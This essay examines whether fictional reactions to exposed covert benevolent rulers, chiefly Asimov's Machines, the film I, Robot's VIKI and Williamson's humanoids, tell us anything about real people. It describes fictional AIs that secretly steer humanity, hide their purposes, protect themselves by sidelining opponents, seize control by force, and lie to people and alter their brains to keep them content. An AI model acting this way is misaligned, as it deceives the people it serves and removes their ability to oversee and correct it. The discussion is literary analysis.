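# Fictional reactions to exposed benevolent rulers as evidence about real people

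## What is being asked, and why stories might mislead

Covert benevolent rule, in which a power secretly manages people's lives, aiming to benefit them, is a recurring premise of science fiction. The manager may be a bank of computers, a race of robots or visitors from space, and the people under it are usually safer, richer or healthier than they would otherwise be. Eventually one or more of them find out. After this exposure, some characters revolt, some give in and some are grateful.

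Whether such reactions are evidence about real people is an open question. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers generalizing from fictional evidence a fallacy. An author who makes a character revolt may have reasons that have nothing to do with how people behave.

Suppose a manager nobody knows about has steered a town of ten thousand people for a generation, and the town is better off for it, with longer lives, no hunger and fewer feuds. Then a surveyor finds the control room.

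### What the surveyor can do

- *Revolt* is an attempt to end the management or escape it. Smashing the control room counts, and so does leaving town.
- *Acceptance* means letting the management continue because she judges it good. Gratitude is its warmest form.
- *Acquiescence* means letting it continue because resistance seems useless or too costly.
- *Keeping the secret* means telling nobody, so that the exposure stops with her.
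- *Despair* is the loss of any point in her own projects, now that she doubts their success was ever hers. She neither fights nor approves.

Acceptance and acquiescence look the same from outside. A novelist can show which it is by reporting the surveyor's thoughts, but someone watching a real town often cannot tell. Keeping the secret overlaps with both, since she may stay silent out of approval or fear. Either way, she now takes part in the management by hiding it from her neighbours.

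What she does may also differ from what the town does. If one resident in a hundred would revolt, an accurate story about that resident would mislead readers about the other ninety-nine. But in a town of ten thousand, that is a hundred people, perhaps enough to wreck the control room, so the town could lose its manager even though nearly everyone would have kept it. Or most residents could want to revolt, but no one does because each is waiting for the others. Fiction tends to follow a single discoverer, often an unusual one whose curiosity or rank led her to the discovery.

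### Paternalism and reactance

Paternalism is interfering with people's choices or knowledge for their own good without their consent. A doctor who hides a grim diagnosis to spare the patient acts paternalistically. So does a parliament that makes drivers wear seat belts for their own safety. The town's manager interferes with both choices and knowledge, and people may object to one but not the other. The surveyor might be furious about the concealment, demand the truth for everyone, and then vote to keep the manager, but a plot whose only outcomes are overthrow or silence leaves out that response.

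Reactance, a term the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, is the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. It can arise even when the freedom had little value to the person. For example, a diner who never orders fish may want it once the waiter rules it out. If human psychology explains fictional revolts, reactance is a likely mechanism, since it could turn people against a manager who had done them nothing but good. But people don't always act on an urge, and the townspeople felt no loss while the management was secret. Their response depends largely on whether they feel the exposure has robbed them of a freedom they thought they had, or see it as surprising news about the past.

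### Four explanations for one revolt

If the surveyor in the story revolts, the ending could have several explanations. The explanation from psychology is that the author has watched people closely and knows they hate being managed. Another is the conflict requirement, the need for a story to have an opposition that builds and then resolves. A contented surveyor might have left the author without a second half. The ending may also come from conviction, if the author, or the editor who paid for the story, thought freedom mattered more than comfort and wanted an ending that showed it. Or the author may have followed a genre convention, a plot pattern that writers and audiences of a kind of fiction have come to expect. One example is the creature that turns on its maker, a plot Isaac Asimov disliked enough to write against.

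Conviction and convention can produce acceptance just as easily. An author who trusts experts will write grateful townspeople.

The explanations also overlap. Editors buy what readers enjoy, and readers may enjoy revolts because they would feel reactance in the surveyor's place. In that case the convention is some evidence about psychology, but only about what people like to imagine themselves doing, which may differ from what they would do.

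### Where the conflict requirement comes from

Aristotle's definitions of plot don't require conflict, though teachers of writing often call the conflict-driven plot Aristotelian. In the *Poetics* he divides every tragedy into a complication and a denouement. The complication runs from the beginning of the story to just before the hero's fortunes change, and it can include events from before the opening scene. The denouement runs from the start of that change to the end. According to CriticaLink's *Guide to Book XVIII*, a University of Hawaii commentary, the turning point is a reversal (peripeteia), a recognition (anagnorisis), or both. An exposure is a recognition almost by definition, and the years of hidden management fit easily among the events before the opening scene. So the surveyor's story has its turning point when she opens the door, whether or not she goes on to fight.

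That obligation is much younger. In 1894 the French critic Ferdinand Brunetière proposed a law of the drama, which the American critic Brander Matthews summed up in *Playwrights on Playmaking*. Under this law, drama differs from other storytelling because its audience wants to see a conflict, "a stark assertion of the human will". A grateful surveyor asserts nothing, so she is undramatic. But Matthews offered the law as what separates plays from other stories, so it gives no reason to expect revolt in a novel or a magazine story. If Brunetière and Matthews were right, plays and films about covert rule should end in revolt more often than printed stories with the same premise.

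Teachers of fiction adopted the rule anyway. The novelist Madeline ffitch, in *The Problem of Neoliberal Realism in Contemporary Fiction*, describes the idea that conflict is essential to craft as a worn truism of the writing workshop. *Some Attempts at (Re)Definition*, an essay in the literary magazine Pleiades, objects to a stricter version, in which the conflict should come from the protagonist and the protagonist should resolve it. The essay argues that this builds a moral stance into technique by presenting life as a matter of free will. A covert benevolent ruler breaks the stricter rule because it secretly solves people's problems for them. An author who has absorbed the rule therefore has a technical motive for getting rid of the ruler, in addition to any political one.

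A writer can easily avoid this problem by putting the exposure on the last page. The exposure then provides the change the story needs, and the characters can accept the ruler's management without weakening the plot. If the exposure comes halfway through, the writer still has half a book to fill, and a revolt is a good way to fill it. A fictional reaction is therefore hard to use as evidence without first checking where in the plot the exposure falls.

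### Le Guin's objection

The science fiction novelist Ursula K. Le Guin rejected the requirement that stories centre on conflict in her essay *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction* (1986). She imagined prehistoric people who lived mostly on gathered plants but told stories mostly about mammoth hunts. In her account, the hunting stories won out because they had blood and a hero, and they brought with them the belief that a narrative should fly like a spear at its target and be mainly about conflict. Le Guin preferred to think of a novel as a bag that holds things in relation to one another. She wrote that conflict may be one of those relations, but that reducing narrative to it "is absurd". In her handbook *Steering the Craft* (quoted in Daily Kos, 2023), she listed other kinds of behaviour that matter as much in a life, including relating, losing, bearing, discovering and parting, and said that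 all stories share change. By that standard, a ruler's exposure is enough to make a story, even if no conflict follows.

Le Guin also admitted that it is hard to make a gripping tale out of gathering wild oats, though she never said it was impossible. Her objection refutes the claim that authors had no choice, but if conflict is unnecessary and still easier to sell, published fiction will lean towards revolt anyway.

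Le Guin came closer to the present question in *A War Without End* (2018), a set of notes on oppression. She observed that most people in most times and places have held inferior status, and that most of them have not rebelled. When they did resist, they did it passively, or so deviously that it hardly showed. She thought science fiction often treats anyone of low status who is not a rebel as despicable or of no consequence: "if a slave is not Spartacus, he is nobody." She was a working novelist describing a convention of the genre that is at odds with history.

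Le Guin's history may apply only partly to exposed benevolent rulers. She gave a judgment without counting cases, and she was writing about harmful rule, most of it quite open. If people seldom rise against rulers who exploit them, a mass rising against a ruler who feeds them seems even less likely. But she attributed much of the passivity to ignorance, since most of the oppressed couldn't have known that any other order was possible. Exposure removes some of that ignorance, because people learn that somebody arranged the order they live in. She also held that nobody who has seen an injustice can unsee it. Her history is good evidence against the idea that people naturally rebel, but it leaves open how they act in the first week after discovering who controls their society.

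Other writers define "conflict" more broadly. *Reimagining Conflict* (2022), from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, extends it to stories driven by curiosity about what lies over the next hill. Any exposure story has conflict in that sense, so the need for conflict can't explain why characters revolt. It can help explain revolt only if "conflict" has Brunetière's narrower meaning, a clash of wills.

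### A form said to do without conflict

If stories don't need conflict, some storytelling tradition should have done without it. The usual candidate is a four-part East Asian form known in Japanese as kishōtenketsu: introduction (*ki*), development (*shō*), turn (*ten*) and conclusion (*ketsu*). It comes from Chinese verse. In a famous four-line poem attributed to Li Bai, a traveller sees moonlight by his bed, takes it for frost, raises his head to the moon, then lowers it and thinks of home. The third line changes direction and the fourth connects the parts, without anyone opposing anyone.

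*The Significance of Plot Without Conflict*, a blog post (Still Eating Oranges, 2012), did much to spread the idea among writers in English. It described Western plots as confrontations in which one side finally dominates, unlike plots in a Chinese and Japanese tradition, which get their interest from exposition and contrast.

This holds up only in part. Gabriel Oh (2025), in *Kishōtenketsu and its potential applications to prose writing*, argues for the form but grants that such a plot may contain conflict, though conflict does not drive it. Oh also cites warnings from Ryuko Kubota, a critic of cross-cultural studies of writing. Kubota noted that researchers had generalized about Japanese prose from a small selection of texts, that Japanese academics do not agree on what kishōtenketsu is, and that several native English speakers had used it in their essays. A form this loosely defined cannot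 support much of a contrast between East and West.

Whether a plot lacks conflict also depends on the reader. One of Oh's examples is Emi Yagi's novel *Diary of a Void*, whose heroine fakes a pregnancy after her mostly male office has left her to clear up too many times. Oh finds no antagonist in the novel, but a workshop teacher would count her colleagues as antagonists. This leaves a smaller claim, that a plot can turn on a discovery with no winner and still hold its readers.

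Oh's other main example happens to be a story of exposed benevolent management. In Eto Mori's *Colorful*, an angel tells a dead soul that it must live in the body of Makoto, a boy who has killed himself, and work out what it did wrong in its previous life. The soul takes no interest in the task until it discovers that it was Makoto all along. It complains briefly ("You tricked me"), but it accepts what was done and is glad. However, the manager is God, whom nobody in the novel can disobey, and Mori wrote the book to offer some rest to young people who are tired of living. A revolt would have undermined that purpose. Mori's conviction explains the soul's gratitude at least as well as psychology does.

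The deity plays of Japanese Noh theatre are a cleaner test. *Deity vs. Warrior Nô Plays*, by the critic Darko Suvin (1996), describes a central figure who first appears as a lay person, usually an old man of the district, and in the second part is revealed as a god who brings blessings. The visitor who meets him and the audience both move from ignorance to knowledge. Suvin finds "no trace of conflict of individual wills" in these plays. People rejoice when the hidden benefactor is revealed, though the resemblance to covert rule is loose because the medieval audience already believed in the gods.

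Suvin connects this with an age when norms could hardly be challenged and the gods personified an ordered country. In a companion essay, Suvin (2022) adds that Zeami, the playwright who did most to shape Noh, seems to have turned these gods from fierce powers that intervened in events into benevolent guarantors of the existing state. The joy is therefore as conventional as any revolt in a science fiction magazine, and removing the requirement for conflict does not reveal human nature.

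### Comparing versions, then comparing people

One way to separate the explanations is to compare the endings of matched versions, which are two tellings of the same premise made under different pressures. If the reaction changes when the author, editor or medium does, the premise alone did not determine it. A reaction that stays the same is more likely to reflect something about people, although a convention shared by both versions could also explain it.

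Three well-known premises allow this comparison. Asimov's Machines, computers that run the world economy, appear in a 1950 story and inspired a 2004 film. Jack Williamson's humanoids, robots that guard people from all harm, appear in a 1947 story and in a sequel that an editor wanted. Philip K. Dick's "Adjustment Team" (1954) became the film *The Adjustment Bureau* (2011). Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) allows a comparison within a single book, because people react differently to its alien rulers' two disclosures.

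There are only three pairs, and a film made half a century after a story differs from it in medium, audience, budget and politics, so nobody can attribute a changed ending to just one of these. Even many more pairs couldn't show what real people do, because every author might share the same mistake. Finding that out requires comparing the stories with real people who learned, in experiments or in their own lives, that someone had lied to them for their own good or arranged their choices without telling them. These deceptions were small compared with those of a ruler that runs a world, so they are better evidence about how people react to the discovery than about whether a whole town would storm the control room.

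## Asimov's Machines, accepted in print and overthrown on film

Asimov's pair is better evidence about what kind of villain an expensive film needs than about what people will tolerate from a ruler, even though it looks like the plainest reversal of the three. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), two people work out that computers are secretly steering the human race, and neither does anything to stop it. In the film *I, Robot* (2004), a computer reasons in much the same way and the hero destroys it. But the story shows almost nothing about how people in general would react, and the film began as a script unconnected with Asimov.

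### The economy goes slightly wrong

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", first published in *Astounding Science Fiction* and collected in *I, Robot* (1950), is set in 2052. One government rules the Earth, and each of its four Regions has a Machine, a giant computer that plans the Region's economy. People know about the Machines and willingly follow their answers, which have ended war, famine and unemployment. When the story opens, nobody knows how much else the Machines manage.

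Nobody can check the Machines, either, because engineers used one artificial brain to design a better one, repeated the step about ten times, and could no longer understand the result. They rely instead on the first of Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders and the Third requires it to protect itself, but the First Law overrides both.

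Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, sends for the robot psychologist Susan Calvin because some of the figures are off. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almadén in Spain are yielding too little, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid men off. None of this matters much in itself, but Byerley worries that the Machines are failing and that war will return without them.

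He has already questioned his four regional deputies, who hardly care. Ching Hso-lin in Shanghai cheerfully calls his job a sinecure, because the Machine does the work. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the tropics, regards the Machine as a labour-saving device that his people could manage without. Madame Szegeczowska in Geneva compares Europe to Greece under the Romans, past its glory and at peace, and finds this pleasant. Hiram Mackenzie in Ottawa insists that the Machine is only a tool and that humans must still think of the right questions.

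These interviews are the closest Asimov comes to showing public opinion. All four deputies accept the Machines' management, which everybody knows about, but Ngoma and Mackenzie accept it at least partly because they believe people are still in charge. They might stop approving if they heard what Calvin is about to tell Byerley.

The deputies also mention some odd details in passing. Rama Vrasayana lost his iodine plant to a more efficient competitor, and the Machine never warned him to modernize. Francisco Villafranca, the canal's engineer, had a cave-in and swore that the Machine had given him one answer before the accident and a different one afterwards. Consolidated Cinnabar has to sell the Almadén mines, which it ran. Byerley discovers that Vrasayana and Villafranca belong to the Society for Humanity, as do five directors of World Steel and at least one man involved at Consolidated Cinnabar.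 The Society is a small association of powerful people who dislike taking orders from a computer and believe that the Machines are destroying human initiative.

Byerley concludes that the Society's members are deliberately ignoring the Machines' instructions so that things will go wrong and the public will lose faith in the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society and make all executives swear that they don't belong to it.

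### Calvin's inference

Calvin tells him that the plan will fail, because disobedience cannot produce these errors. The Machine learns how far, and in which direction, each executive tends to stray from his instructions, and it adjusts its next answer to compensate. For example, if a steel director always makes a tenth less than the Machine tells him to, the Machine can ask him for a ninth more than the world needs, and he will make the right amount. So if the Society's members are doing badly, the Machines must intend it.

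This seems to break the First Law. Calvin answers that the Machines work for humanity as a whole, so for them the law protects humanity rather than each individual. Economic upheaval would harm humanity most, and its most likely cause is the destruction of the Machines. They must therefore preserve themselves, which they do by easing their enemies out of positions of influence while hurting them as little as possible. Vrasayana has a new job with less pay and responsibility, and Villafranca no longer runs an important project.

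Calvin admits that this is a guess. Her one direct clue is that when Byerley's staff asked a Machine to explain the steel figures, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." She takes this as a refusal, because knowing the explanation would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, which the First Law forbids. She thinks the Machines may be leading the world towards small farming communities, total urbanization, or a caste society, and that they should not announce which, because people who know only what they are used to would fight the change.

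That last remark is the story's only prediction about how the public would react. Calvin assumes that people who knew where the Machines were taking them would try to stop it, and this is one of her reasons for thinking that a benevolent Machine has to hide its purpose. Humanity in "The Evitable Conflict" doesn't know that computers are deciding its future, so the story doesn't show people who are content with that arrangement.

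Byerley protests that this means the Society was right and mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that mankind never had one, because it was always at the mercy of weather, war and economic forces that it did not understand. The Machines now understand those forces, she says, and nobody can stop the Machines. "How horrible!" says Byerley. "Perhaps how wonderful!" says Calvin, because from now on humanity can avoid every conflict and only the Machines are unavoidable.

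Calvin accepts the Machines' rule, but she also believes that resistance is impossible, so her approval is never tested by a real choice. Byerley's reaction is harder to classify because Asimov gives him no further lines. He may be acquiescing, despairing or still thinking. A 2026 article in Deseret News treats the ending as a question that Asimov left for his readers to settle. That is a fair reading of the last two speeches, but Asimov was hardly neutral, since Calvin wins every earlier argument in the story and gets the last word.

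### Who finds out

Neither person in the room is typical. Calvin has devoted her life to robots, and in "Evidence", the preceding story in the book, she says she likes them much better than human beings. Byerley may not be human at all. In the same story, a political rival accuses him of being a robot built by a crippled lawyer to live in his place. Byerley clears himself by punching a heckler in front of a crowd, which the First Law forbids a robot to do to a human. Calvin later points out to him that a robot could have thrown the punch if the heckler was also a robot. She believes this is what happened, but Byerley eventually had his body atomized and left no proof.

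If Calvin is right that Byerley is a robot, the only human who reacts to the Machines' secret in this story is a woman who prefers robots, and the character horrified by it is a robot. Earth would also have had a second hidden benevolent ruler, whose secret Calvin kept. She tells Byerley that a robot would make an ideal head of government but would have to step down after a decent term, because it would hurt people to learn that a robot had ruled them. Asimov thus relies twice in one book on the assumption that people would hate to find out who ruled them.

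The book loosens the secrecy a little. Asimov joined the stories with a frame in which Calvin, aged 75, tells them to a young reporter whose news agency can reach three billion people. The reporter is horrified to hear about Byerley, and when she adds that the Machines are running the world, he starts to object, but she cuts him off. On the last page he mentions that she has just died at 82, so he is finishing his account about seven years later. If he publishes it, everyone will know, but Asimov ends the book without showing any public reaction. The 1950 ending therefore can't serve as even a fictional picture of popular acceptance. The two characters who learn from Calvin that robots have taken charge both first react with horror.

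### Why Asimov would not write a robot revolt

Asimov (1964) explained in *The Rest of the Robots* that he had been writing against a plot he kept meeting in the science fiction he read in the 1930s, in which "robots were created and destroyed their creator". He wrote that clause three times in a row to convey the boredom. He traced the plot to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers wipe out mankind, and he thought the poison gas of the First World War had helped to make the dangerous scientist a stock figure.

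Asimov resented the moral that some knowledge is forbidden. He treated robots as manufactured products. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, so engineers who could build a thinking robot would surely build safeguards into it. The safeguards might be imperfect, but no robot of his would turn on its maker just to punish him for making it.

Asimov called the opposite attitude the Frankenstein complex. A page on technophobia from Aberystwyth University gives one of his later definitions, "the unreasoning human fear of robots", and cites a 1981 essay in which he described his robot stories as a deliberate fight against it. In another Aberystwyth excerpt from that essay, he discussed an old fear that machinery saps people's spirit, and gave the example of a Spartan king who saw a catapult at work and mourned the end of valour. The Society for Humanity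 makes essentially the same complaint. Mackenzie dismisses its members as people who would once have opposed mathematics or the art of writing.

Asimov was not the only writer to reverse the old plot. Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) cites Eando Binder's stories about the robot Adam Link, which began in 1939 and influenced Asimov. The first was called "I, Robot", a title that Asimov's publisher reused against his wishes. Binder's robot is gentle, but people mistake him for a killer. By 1950 the misunderstood robot was becoming a genre convention.

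Asimov's conviction explains much of "The Evitable Conflict", including why the Machines kill nobody and why their opponents are resentful men clinging to their positions. It doesn't fully justify calling the Machines' rule "wonderful". His comparison to a pressure cooker's safety valve supports trusting a machine that does what its owner wants, but the Machines now make the choices themselves.

To make acceptance reasonable, Asimov also had to assume that the Machines know what is good for humanity better than humanity does and cannot want anything else. He could stipulate this, and Calvin can rely on it because she knows the First Law is built in. Real people who uncover a hidden manager have no such guarantee. They have to judge its intentions from its actions, which include deceiving them.

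Asimov also did not need a revolt to make the plot work. A University of Michigan page quotes his remark that the Three Laws were just ambiguous enough to supply the conflicts he needed for new stories. "The Evitable Conflict" is a puzzle whose solution, the exposure, comes in the last few pages, so Asimov had little story left to fill after it. But one reader who has reviewed Asimov's stories finds this one weak, with no action or movement, and is put off by its air of helplessness.

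### Human managers, abolished

In Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* (1955), human beings do the same kind of job as the Machines. The Eternals, a corps of men who live outside ordinary time, revise history to reduce suffering. The people of each century know them only as traders who carry goods between the centuries. The Eternals' covert benevolent rule is on a larger scale than the Machines', and Asimov has his characters abolish it.

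Andrew Harlan, a technician who carries out the changes, falls in love with a woman named Noÿs Lambent. When he believes that his superiors have taken her from him, he sabotages Eternity in a rage, then repents and sets out to repair the damage. Noÿs turns out to come from a distant future that the Eternals cannot enter. She tells him that by protecting people from every danger, the Eternals also prevented the ventures that would have taken them into space early. When humans finally reached the stars, other species had already settled them, and mankind lost heart and died out. Harlan, who has a weapon trained on her, decides not to use it, and Eternity never comes into existence.

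Asimov could approve of the Machines and condemn the Eternals without contradicting himself. His declared conviction was about robots, and the Eternals are jealous, fallible men with no First Law to restrain them. He would not have written *The End of Eternity* if he had believed that hidden managers in general are good for people.

Asimov may instead have judged each set of managers by results, an explanation that fits equally well. The Machines prevent war, whereas the Eternals bring about the extinction of the species. Harlan's first attack on Eternity looks much like reactance, since he is trying to get back something his superiors have taken away. Yet he regrets it, and Asimov bases the final decision on Noÿs's argument about consequences. Neither work has a character who accepts that the management is doing people good but ends it for the sake of freedom alone.

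Like the earlier story, *The End of Eternity* shows no public reaction. Harlan, who revolts, is one of the managers, and the billions whose lives he has been editing never learn that he existed.

Asimov never gave up the belief that robots would be harmless, but he changed his mind more than once about whether they should be in charge. In "... That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), he disclosed that the Machines had shut themselves down after deciding that people's dependence on them was a form of harm. The critic Gary Westfahl (2004), in *A.I.: Artificial Incompetence, or, Robots Just Don't Understand*, recalls that Asimov's later robot hero, R. Daneel Olivaw, had robots withdraw from human civilization so that people could develop on their own. Daneel acted under a "Zeroth Law" that placed humanity above any individual. This law formalized Calvin's reasoning of 1950 but led him to nearly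 the opposite policy. In Asimov's last novels, however, Daneel himself stays behind in disguise and helps to steer a galactic empire.

### A script called *Hardwired*

The revolt in the film did not begin as a response to any of this. Jeff Vintar, its first screenwriter, described the script's history in a 2004 Screenwriter's Utopia interview, *Jeff Vintar was Hardwired for I,ROBOT*. About ten years earlier, he had written a murder mystery called *Hardwired*, which he sold to Disney in 1995. It was set on one floor of a building, where a detective investigated a death and every suspect was a robot, cyborg, computer or hologram. Disney moved the story to a space station. In the last Disney draft Vintar saw, marines had replaced the detective and were hunting a monster.

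Fox took an interest in *Hardwired* around 1999, went back to Vintar's original script and expanded its setting from one building to a whole city. The studio obtained the rights to Asimov's book only after that, and asked whether *Hardwired* could become *I, Robot*. Vintar renamed his heroine Susan Calvin, made her a robot psychologist, added the Three Laws and renamed the company that makes the robots. Almost the only other borrowing from Asimov was a scene from his story "Little Lost Robot", in which a robot hides among identical robots.

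The cost of filming a city full of robots also changed the story, and by Vintar's account the pressure was always for less talk and more action. When the actor Will Smith joined, his popularity justified the cost, and a second writer, Akiva Goldsman, came in to turn the script into what Vintar called "a Will Smith event film". The hiding scene grew from 50 robots in Vintar's script to 1,000 in the final one, and the detective's task grew from solving a murder to saving the world.

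The villain also changed, from a smiley-faced robot called Hector in *Hardwired* to the omnipresent computer VIKI, according to Bullard and Weiss in *I, Robot Didn’t Actually Start Off as an Isaac Asimov Adaptation*. The studio wanted the change, which Vintar still regretted in 2023. Bullard and Weiss put the film's budget at $120 million and its worldwide takings at more than $353 million.

The pressure on writers to include conflict often seems vague, but in this case it has an identifiable cause. The robots were expensive, so the film needed a star, and the star's audience expected fights. Some of Asimov's own readers shared that expectation. In *Robyn Asimov defends 'I, Robot' movie*, a forum thread about his daughter's support for the film, one reader reasoned that films, unlike books, need built-in escapism. Christianity Today noted in its review that Asimov himself had conceded that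 he was a cerebral writer whose stories would need heavy changes for the screen.

The novelist Harlan Ellison wrote an *I, Robot* screenplay in 1978 that was more faithful than Fox's film. Asimov praised it, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *I, Robot* entry, but no studio produced it. So the medium alone did not determine what kind of film Fox made.

This history makes the story and the film a weaker matched pair, because the film did not start from Asimov's premise. The filmmakers already had a murder mystery full of suspect robots and added Asimov's laws late in the process. Nobody considered Calvin's "wonderful" and decided that modern audiences would reject it.

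### What VIKI does

Even so, the film's premise is very close to Asimov's. In the Chicago of 2035, VIKI runs the systems of the company that makes the world's robots. It concludes that, because humans wage war and poison their planet, the law against letting them come to harm requires it to take control, restrict their freedom and sacrifice some of them to protect the rest. Calvin attributed the same step to the Machines when she argued that their First Law puts humanity before any one person.

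VIKI acts on this conclusion by using household robots as an army. They order people indoors under a curfew and kill those who resist, and crowds fight them in the streets. Del Spooner, a detective who already distrusted robots, breaks into the company's headquarters with Susan Calvin and Sonny, a robot that can disregard the Three Laws. They destroy VIKI, and the occupation ends.

The philosopher Kelley Ross (2004), in *I, Robot*, identifies the definition of harm as the most important difference between the story and the film. Asimov's robots could never threaten or imprison people, because making people unhappy counts as harm. The Machines therefore have to work indirectly, through the economy. VIKI has a narrower idea of harm and can use force, which makes it barely benevolent by the standard of the 1950 story.

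The film's revolt is therefore poor evidence about how people respond to benevolent management. People will fight a robot that is trying to kill them whatever they think of paternalism, so reactance isn't needed to explain the revolt. The order of events also differs. VIKI's plan is secret only during its preparation, and the public first encounters it as a coup and starts fighting before anyone has learned who is responsible or why. Asimov's story does include hidden benevolent rule, but the public never learns of it, so neither version shows how people react to such a discovery.

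The violence suggests that the filmmakers may have thought concealment and control would not be enough to put viewers on Spooner's side. They could have had him find out that a computer was secretly making dangerous men lose their jobs, and smash it for that, but he would have been harder to like. Making the ruler murderous removes any doubt about whether the revolt is justified. This is only a guess, because a Will Smith film would have had killer robots in any case.

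### Travesty or reply

Westfahl thought that Asimov's readers would see the film as a travesty. He considered pacifism Asimov's defining quality, and observed that the main action in an Asimov story is usually people standing around reasoning. The film used the Frankenstein plot that Asimov had set out to replace, in a variant that Westfahl credited chiefly to Jack Williamson, where robots oppress people because they care for them too much. He argued that VIKI's benevolent philosophy was added afterwards to explain the scenes in which robots attack Spooner.

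The script's history partly supports him. The story had its detective and suspect robots before it had the Three Laws, and the action grew in scale late in development. But *Hardwired*, Vintar's original script, was a talkative puzzle much closer to Asimov's style than the finished film, so the violence came more from the studio's needs than from Vintar's idea.

The review site Moria likewise saw the kind of story that Asimov had tried to avoid, and called the climax little more than a rehash of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an earlier film in which a defence computer takes over the world for humanity's good. But *Colossus* ends with the computer still in command and its designer swearing that he will never accept it, so the revolt does not always succeed in Hollywood films on this premise.

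The A.V. Club's *Critics were wrong about the Will Smith “adaptation” of I, Robot* defends the film, arguing that it honours the spirit of the stories because it raises a real question about paternalism, namely whether a robot whose first duty is to prevent harm should stop people from smoking. It also argues that the Patriot Act, the 2001 American law that widened the government's powers of surveillance, influenced the film. If so, the revolt came partly from conviction, at a time when Americans were arguing about how much freedom to give up for safety. A reader replied that the book and the film share a late twist, which the book presents as good news and the film as bad. This is nearly right, but the twist itself also changed, because VIKI's robots kill people, while Asimov's Machines only cause a few executives to lose their posts.

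Ross goes further and prefers the film's ending. He reads Sonny as the film's reply to Asimov. A robot under the First Law would have to keep protecting people from ever subtler harms, but Sonny doesn't have to, so he can take their side. When VIKI explains its plan to him, he objects that it seems "heartless".

Ross also attacks the 1950 story on its economics. He argues that an economy exists to satisfy what individual people want, and that Machines steering it towards their own idea of the good would have to frustrate inventors and customers, whose unhappiness the First Law is supposed to prevent. Ross is a strong believer in free markets, and his argument is about what people ought to think of the Machines, which may differ from what they would think. But it exposes a weak point in Calvin's case. Nobody in the story asks Vrasayana how badly he was hurt, and Calvin counts him as barely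 hurt because he still earns a living.

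## Williamson's humanoids and the editor who wanted a sequel

The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) control people far more tightly than Asimov's Machines do, and they do it openly, with their purpose printed on a sign in a shop window. Since nobody in the story has to work out who is in charge, it is poor evidence about how people react when a hidden ruler is exposed.

Williamson's humanoid stories are better evidence about editors than about how real people would react to benevolent rulers. Less than a year after the first story, Williamson reused its premise in the same magazine, after the editor, John W. Campbell, asked for a sequel and suggested an idea for it. The two versions share an author, an editor and a readership, so they match more closely than Asimov's story and a film made half a century later. The robots win in both versions, but the hero ends up feeling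 quite different in the second.

### A free trial

The story first appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, and Sam Moskowitz reprinted it in *Doorway Into Time*. Its hero, Underhill, sells big, clumsy household androids in a small town called Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds a competitor's new building on his way home. Small black robots run it without human staff, and the sign gives their Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." A single brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls them all.

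The humanoids offer every household a free trial. Anyone who wants the complete service must sign over all their property, and most of the town's business owners soon do. One of Underhill's salesmen phones to resign because his humanoid says he needn't work any more. The bank, impressed by the newcomers' deposit, cuts off Underhill's credit. His wife, Aurora, accepts the trial and is thrilled with it because the robot cleans, cooks, does her hair and gives their daughter her music lesson.

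The humanoids then add more restrictions, each of which follows from the directive. Driving is dangerous, so they do it. Somebody might drown himself or jump, so only a humanoid can work the taps or open a window. When Underhill asks for doorknobs, the humanoids tell him that people don't need to open doors. Aurora loses her stove, knives and sewing needles, then her novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations, and finally her sweets, because being overweight shortens life. Underhill finds her in tears, begging to be rid of the robots. Their son loses his football and tries to run away. Their daughter, who dreamed of being a great musician, gives up the violin, although nobody has forbidden it, because she will never play as well as her teachers.

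Williamson describes a believable order of feelings, in which the family likes the service until it takes away something each of them cares about. Underhill's reaction to losing the doorknobs is almost a textbook case of reactance, because he had presumably never thought about them until he couldn't have them. But the family is reacting to restrictions they run into every day, whereas a covert ruler's subjects might never notice theirs.

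### The beam that fails

Aurora's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, invented the humanoids. His research had led to a war that ruined his planet, and he built them to save people from themselves. Now he wants to destroy them. He is assembling a device on the kitchen table of the flat over Underhill's garage. It will set off nuclear fusion in the seas of Wing IV and destroy the central brain. Underhill builds the sighting instrument with tools he has to steal from his own basement.

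When they switch on the beam, the robots across the alley go on building. One breaks the lock, disconnects the device and explains cheerfully that they knew about the project all along. They let Sledge finish because their fuel is limited and they need fusion power to go on serving mankind. Sledge collapses and gives up the exemption from their care that he had built into them. By the next day they have operated on his brain. He no longer remembers inventing the humanoids, and he thinks that whoever did was pretty wonderful.

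A humanoid tells Underhill that the surgeons removed a tumour that had given Sledge delusions. Underhill knows this is a lie. On the drive home the humanoid notices him trembling and asks whether he is unwell. He forces a laugh, says he always knew the old man was a liar, and insists that he is "perfectly happy, under the Prime Directive", so he won't need an operation. The story ends with his hands folded on his knees.

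The story does contain one small exposure, when Underhill discovers that the humanoids deceive people to keep them content. He acquiesces and pretends to accept. But as with VIKI's killer robots, the threat makes his reaction weak evidence of how people would respond to the exposure itself, since almost anyone threatened with brain surgery would claim to be happy.

For years Sledge had supposed that everyone except "a thwarted few" was grateful to the humanoids. Then a man walked across a radioactive wasteland to shoot him, and the humanoids mentioned that many people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis to make them happy. Sledge went to look at the people his machines were serving, found them idle and hopeless, and tried to change the directive. He does revolt after a discovery, but he is the humanoids' builder, and he discovers that the gratitude was partly manufactured.

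### A crib in the Sierra Madre

In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), Larry McCaffery suggested that the story contained a child's rebellion against a protective mother, and Williamson agreed. Williamson had spent his first three years on a ranch in the mountains of Sonora, Mexico, where his mother feared kidnappers, mountain lions and the scorpions on the mud floor. His father built him a crib, and his mother apparently kept him in it when he should have been out crawling. Williamson said he had felt overprotected by people he couldn't hate because he loved them, and that this left him with a deep distrust of benevolent protection.

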